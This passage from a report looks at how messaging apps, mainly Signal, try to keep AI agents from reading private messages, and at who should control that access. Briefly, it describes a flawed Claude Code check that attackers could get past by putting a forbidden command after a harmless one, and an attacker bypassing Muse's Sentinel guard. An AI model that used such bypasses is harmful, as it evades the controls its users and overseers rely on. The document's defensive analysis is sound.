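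Integrity labels, which record where data came from, solve part of the problem. The software can refuse to pay an account number that came from an email, or show the user that a claim about a restaurant came from an anonymous review. But a label doesn't show whether a claim is true. An honest plumber may also email his account number, and the software would refuse to pay him too.

All these guarantees assume that the enforcing code works. Zhou and colleagues describe a faulty update to Claude Code in March 2026 that made it check only the first command against its list of forbidden commands when several were joined on one line. An attacker could therefore get a forbidden command past the check by putting a harmless one first.

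The designers try to keep the critical code simple or reuse code that others have studied. Stanley and colleagues gave GAAP its own small language because existing tools for tracking data through Python programs are incomplete. ELBA uses an established Haskell library for information-flow control, for which researchers have published correctness proofs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also recommends a smaller language for CaMeL's plans, along with an interpreter whose running time doesn't depend on private data.

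Even correct code fails if an attacker can change or bypass it, as NebuSec did with Muse's Sentinel. If GAAP's interpreter ran in the same process as an image library, an attacker who exploited the library could change the labels or skip the check. The interpreter should therefore run with the broker, outside the sandbox that opens strangers' files.

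## Keeping an app's data out of agents' reach

Only the agent's developer or user can apply the controls described so far, so Ben can't use any of them when he writes to the dinner assistant's user about his heart medication. The maker of the app he writes in can do a little more. Signal has tried several ways to keep agents away from its users' messages, and each has left gaps.

### Why encryption stops at the device

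End-to-end encryption protects a message between devices. Ben's phone encrypts the text, Signal's servers pass it on without being able to read it, and the user's phone decrypts it. The app then has to give readable text to the operating system, which draws it on the screen and may show it in a notification. As Shivam explains, an agent with permission to use those functions doesn't need the encryption keys or access to Signal's servers to read the message.

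Stronger encryption would therefore not help. Signal controls how its app encrypts, stores and sends messages, but the operating system decides which other programs can see the screen. An agent that reads a message there may save it in its own database or send it to a server. Even if Ben set the message to disappear after a day, the agent's copy could remain.

### Blocking Recall on Windows

Signal first took action against Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores their text in a searchable database on the computer. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, withdrew it after heavy criticism and brought back a revised version a year later. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Signal warned that the database could keep even disappearing messages indefinitely.

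A Windows program can mark its window as protected, which keeps that window out of every screenshot. Signal's countermeasure uses this feature, which was built to stop people from copying films. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on Signal's blog, announced that the app would protect its window by default on Windows 11.

The mark affects every program that captures the screen. It blocks ordinary screenshots of chats, and jlund warned that some screen readers and magnifiers might not work properly. A user who relies on these tools can turn the protection off after confirming a warning, but Recall can then record her chats unless she switches it off.

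Microsoft could have offered a more precise setting. It already left private browsing windows out of Recall by default, as jlund pointed out, but gave developers no similar option for a messaging app. jlund wrote that Signal would have to stop supporting any platform that became unsuitable for private apps. That would also hurt users, who would lose Signal on their computers.

### The changes of 20 November 2026

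By autumn 2026, the assistants built into phones could also read the screen. Apple's Siri AI does this through Onscreen Awareness, and Google's Gemini has a similar feature. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) announced that Signal would restrict both.

On iOS 27, Signal by default turns on a new setting called Block Siri AI, which prevents screenshots inside the app. A reporter who tried to take one got the Signal logo on a white background, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026). TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* adds that users can pause the protection for 10 minutes to take a screenshot.

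Signal needed a different method on Android because many phone makers' versions give an app no reliable way to detect screenshot attempts once the app has disabled them. Signal decided that blocking all screenshots would make the app worse to use. Instead, it turns on its existing Screen security setting when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. This inconveniences most users less, but it can't stop an assistant that Signal fails to detect.

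On both kinds of phone, Signal also shows a prompt that offers to turn the protection off. The prompt explains why a screenshot or an assistant's request failed, but it may lead people to remove the protection permanently to save one picture. The 10-minute pause on the iPhone is safer because the protection returns automatically.

Signal has no equivalent for the Mac. Whittaker wrote in a footnote quoted by TechRadar that the company "cannot reliably block screenshots on macOS". The Mac's protections against continuous screen recording don't cover single screenshots, and Apple has replaced older functions with ones that work only for streaming and copy-protected media. Signal advises Mac users to block Siri from using the app, but that setting has no effect on other companies' agents.

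| Device | What Signal does | What the user loses | What an agent may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Hides its window from all screenshots | Screenshots, and possibly a working screen reader or magnifier | Notifications and files |
| iPhone with iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots in the app | Screenshots, and Siri's help with what is on the screen | Files |
| Android phone | Blocks screen capture after detecting an assistant | Screenshots, and the assistant's help with a chat | Notifications, files and any screen reading Signal doesn't detect |
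| Mac | Recommends excluding Signal from Siri | Siri features and search results for Signal | Screenshots, accessibility functions, notifications and files |

These changes would not have stopped Muse in either test where it read Signal messages, because the Android setting doesn't cover notifications and the Mac has no block. The new protections mainly help against the phone makers' own assistants.

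### Notifications and files

A user can hide most of what notifications reveal to an agent by changing a setting. Activist Checklist recommends setting Signal's notifications to "No Name or Content". An agent that reads notifications can then learn that a message arrived, and when, but not who sent it or what it says. The drawback is that the user has to open the app to find out whether a message is urgent, and an assistant that is supposed to watch for her friends' replies about dinner will no longer see them.

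Files are harder for Signal to protect. Whittaker acknowledges that an agent might retrieve content already stored on the device. For example, if the user saves Ben's photo of his prescription to her Downloads folder, an agent with access to that folder can open it. Signal could warn her before she saves the photo, but it can't control the copy afterwards.

### Apple's list of excluded apps

In iOS 27.2, Apple added a setting called Excluded Apps, which lets users pick apps that Siri, search and suggestions may not access. Apple described it in release notes on 26 October 2026. The setting met one demand of a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, according to *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026).

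Excluding an app also stops Siri from reading it on the screen, but the user loses all of Siri's features in that app, such as suggested replies, and the app's content disappears from the phone's search. Engadget's *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri* notes that the list of excluded apps is empty until the user adds one. The same update gave Siri AI access to more data, including voicemails and Safari history, so a person who never opens the settings now shares more than before.

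The setting matters only where Siri AI is available. Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU or mainland China, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026).

Siri AI can search another company's app only if the developer supports a framework called App Intents or lets the phone index the app's content, according to Engadget's *Siri can index more of your personal data*. But a developer who keeps data out of the index still has to show it on the screen, where Onscreen Awareness can read it, so Signal had to resort to blocking screenshots.

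### Does protected cloud processing solve the problem?

Siri AI does some of its work on the phone and sends some to Apple's servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says it doesn't store the data after answering a request and that its staff can't see it. Such designs belong to a wider approach called confidential computing, which protects data while a server is processing it.

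Whittaker replies that confidential computing is not a complete solution because the provider still decides how much privacy users get. She and Apple could both be right. Even if Apple's servers handle data as the company says, Apple could let Siri keep more text on the phone in its next release, and Signal could not prevent it.

A reasonable reply to her is that anyone who uses Signal on an iPhone already trusts Apple, which writes the software that displays their messages and could always have copied them. Signal has never been able to guarantee privacy against a dishonest operating system. But reading the screen used to require a breach of that trust, and now it is an advertised feature. It also creates new copies of the messages, which someone else may obtain.

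Even privacy advocates disagree about whether copies on the phone matter. In April 2026, before iOS 27, Library Freedom Project's *We All Use Signal But Is It Safe?* (2026) called viral posts about Siri reading Signal messages misleading. It argued that Siri's data stayed on the encrypted iPhone, and that anyone who could get into the phone could read the messages in Signal anyway. The second argument holds for messages still in Signal, but not for those that have disappeared from the app and remain in the assistant's data. Siri AI also sends some requests to servers, which weakens the claim that everything stays on the phone. jlund, by contrast, warned that a model running locally isn't automatically safe, since it could use its access to build an advertising profile.

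### Who should decide?

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to opt an app out of AI access. The opt-out would cover the screen, files, notifications and other system functions, without making the app less useful. For example, if an agent requested a screenshot, the operating system would leave out Signal's window, but a screen magnifier would still work.

Meta and Google answered the Muse tests by pointing to the permissions that users grant. Meta also argues that agents have to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages*.

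Two campaign groups propose other controls. EFF would require the user's opt-in consent before an assistant built into the system could read encrypted conversations. *AI Snitches*, an open letter from Fight for the Future, proposes letting developers ban agents from their apps without users being able to override the ban, and a private mode that any participant in a conversation can turn on.

The main differences are who decides and what happens if nobody changes a setting.

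| Arrangement | Who decides | If nobody changes anything |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, as Meta and Google defend them | The user | One permission granted at setup may cover every app |
| Apple's Excluded Apps | The user, for each app | Siri AI can use the app |
| EFF's consent rule | The user | The built-in assistant can't read encrypted chats |
| Signal's opt-out | The developer | The developer's choice applies |
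| Fight for the Future's developer ban | The developer, and the user can't override it | The developer's choice applies |
| Fight for the Future's private mode | Anyone in the conversation | Agents can't read private chats |

Meta is right about what the agent needs, but it treats the user's permission as enough. Even if she knows exactly what she is granting, she can't give permission on Ben's behalf.

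### Users who want their agent to read their messages

Some users will want the access that Signal blocks. The dinner assistant needs to know whether Ana and Ben can come on Friday, and their answers may be in a Signal chat. If the user couldn't override the developer's ban, she would have to copy the replies by hand.

This objection is strong against the ban in Fight for the Future's letter but weaker against what Signal does now, because Signal lets users turn its protections off. Whittaker doesn't say in her demand whether users could override the opt-out she wants. A good version would block agents by default and let the user allow one agent to read one chat for a short time. The assistant could then get the answers about Friday without getting ten years of messages. Ben still couldn't veto the access, but far less of what he wrote would be exposed.

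### Screen readers and agents

Assistive tools need much the same access to other apps as agents do. Signal's jlund raised this problem in 2025, warning about screen readers on Windows. Whittaker has since complained that agents use accessibility settings, which exist to help people, as a "skeleton key".

An operating system could use permissions to separate screen readers from agents. The beta of macOS 27.3 already has one permission for assistive technology and another for other programs that control apps. If Apple let developers block only the second, a screen reader could still read Signal but an agent could not. Apple would then have to stop agent makers from asking for the assistive permission.

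An app can't block AI agents without also blocking assistive tools when the agent is the assistive tool. Engadget notes that Onscreen Awareness can be useful for accessibility. A user with poor eyesight might ask Siri to read a chat aloud and explain a photo in it, so a block on AI would take away help she depends on. The platform could maintain a list of approved assistive programs, but wrongly excluding a program would shut out a disabled user, and wrongly approving one would let an agent in. A switch she can use herself is safer for her than such a list.

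### Could apps use the block against competitors?

An opt-out open to every developer would also attract companies that want to protect their business. In 2025 Whittaker said that Spotify wouldn't want to give other companies access to its users' data, because it uses that data for recommendations and advertising, according to Observer. She didn't offer this as an objection to the opt-out, but a listener may want to allow that access so that her agent can move her playlists to a cheaper service. A shop could likewise block agents to stop them from comparing its prices.

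One remedy is to let users override the block in every app except those that hold other people's private messages. If Apple or Google decided which apps qualified for the exception, the company that makes the phone's assistant would also decide which apps could block it, which is the kind of power Signal objects to. A narrow public definition, such as any app with end-to-end encrypted conversations, would leave less room for favouritism. The block should also apply equally to the platform's own assistant and to outside ones, or it would give Siri and Gemini an advantage over Muse.

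### What about the other person's device?

No setting on Ben's phone can stop the user from retyping his message or photographing her screen, or control what her agent does. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out that an assistant can still read a conversation on the other person's device if that person has turned the protection off.

An agent can expose far more than a person who copies one chosen message, as with OpenAI's Messages plug-in. An opt-out can prevent much of that larger exposure, so a block can be useful even if people can still copy messages.

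The default setting matters more in larger conversations, because one unprotected device is enough to expose the whole conversation. If each of n people has the protection on with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that everyone is protected is qⁿ. Suppose 95% of people leave the protection on if it is on by default, but only 20% turn it on if it is off by default.

| People in the conversation | Everyone protected if it starts on | Everyone protected if it starts off |
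|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 4% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 60% | About one in 10 million |

The percentages are invented, and friends may copy one another's settings, which would raise the chances. A single member who reads the group on a Mac would lower them, because Signal has no block there. The comparison still shows why Signal's default protects groups far better than a list each person has to fill in. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (2026), Klosowski also welcomed that users only need to update the app.

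### How the platforms have responded

Apple, Google and Microsoft did not immediately comment on Signal's post, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Apple also had not answered TechRadar by the time it published. El Destape's *La grave falla interna en la nueva inteligencia artificial de Meta* reports that Google said earlier that week it was considering giving people more control, but gives no details or date.

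Whittaker wrote that Google and Apple were talking to Signal about how their systems should treat private apps, and that she was "cautiously optimistic", but she announced no commitment from either company. On 1 December, Engadget still described a list that iPhone users have to fill in themselves.

Signal's second demand, better documentation, should be easier to meet. Its developers spent months examining Android and iOS to find out what happens when an assistant reads an app's data. The platforms could publish that information without settling who may override a block, and outsiders could then check whether the existing controls work.

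Until then, the dinner assistant's user can update Signal, remove message text from its notifications and add it to Siri's excluded apps on her iPhone and Mac. She can also avoid using Signal on any Mac where an agent may control the screen. To check that these steps worked, she can repeat the unusual-word test from her access list, this time on Signal.
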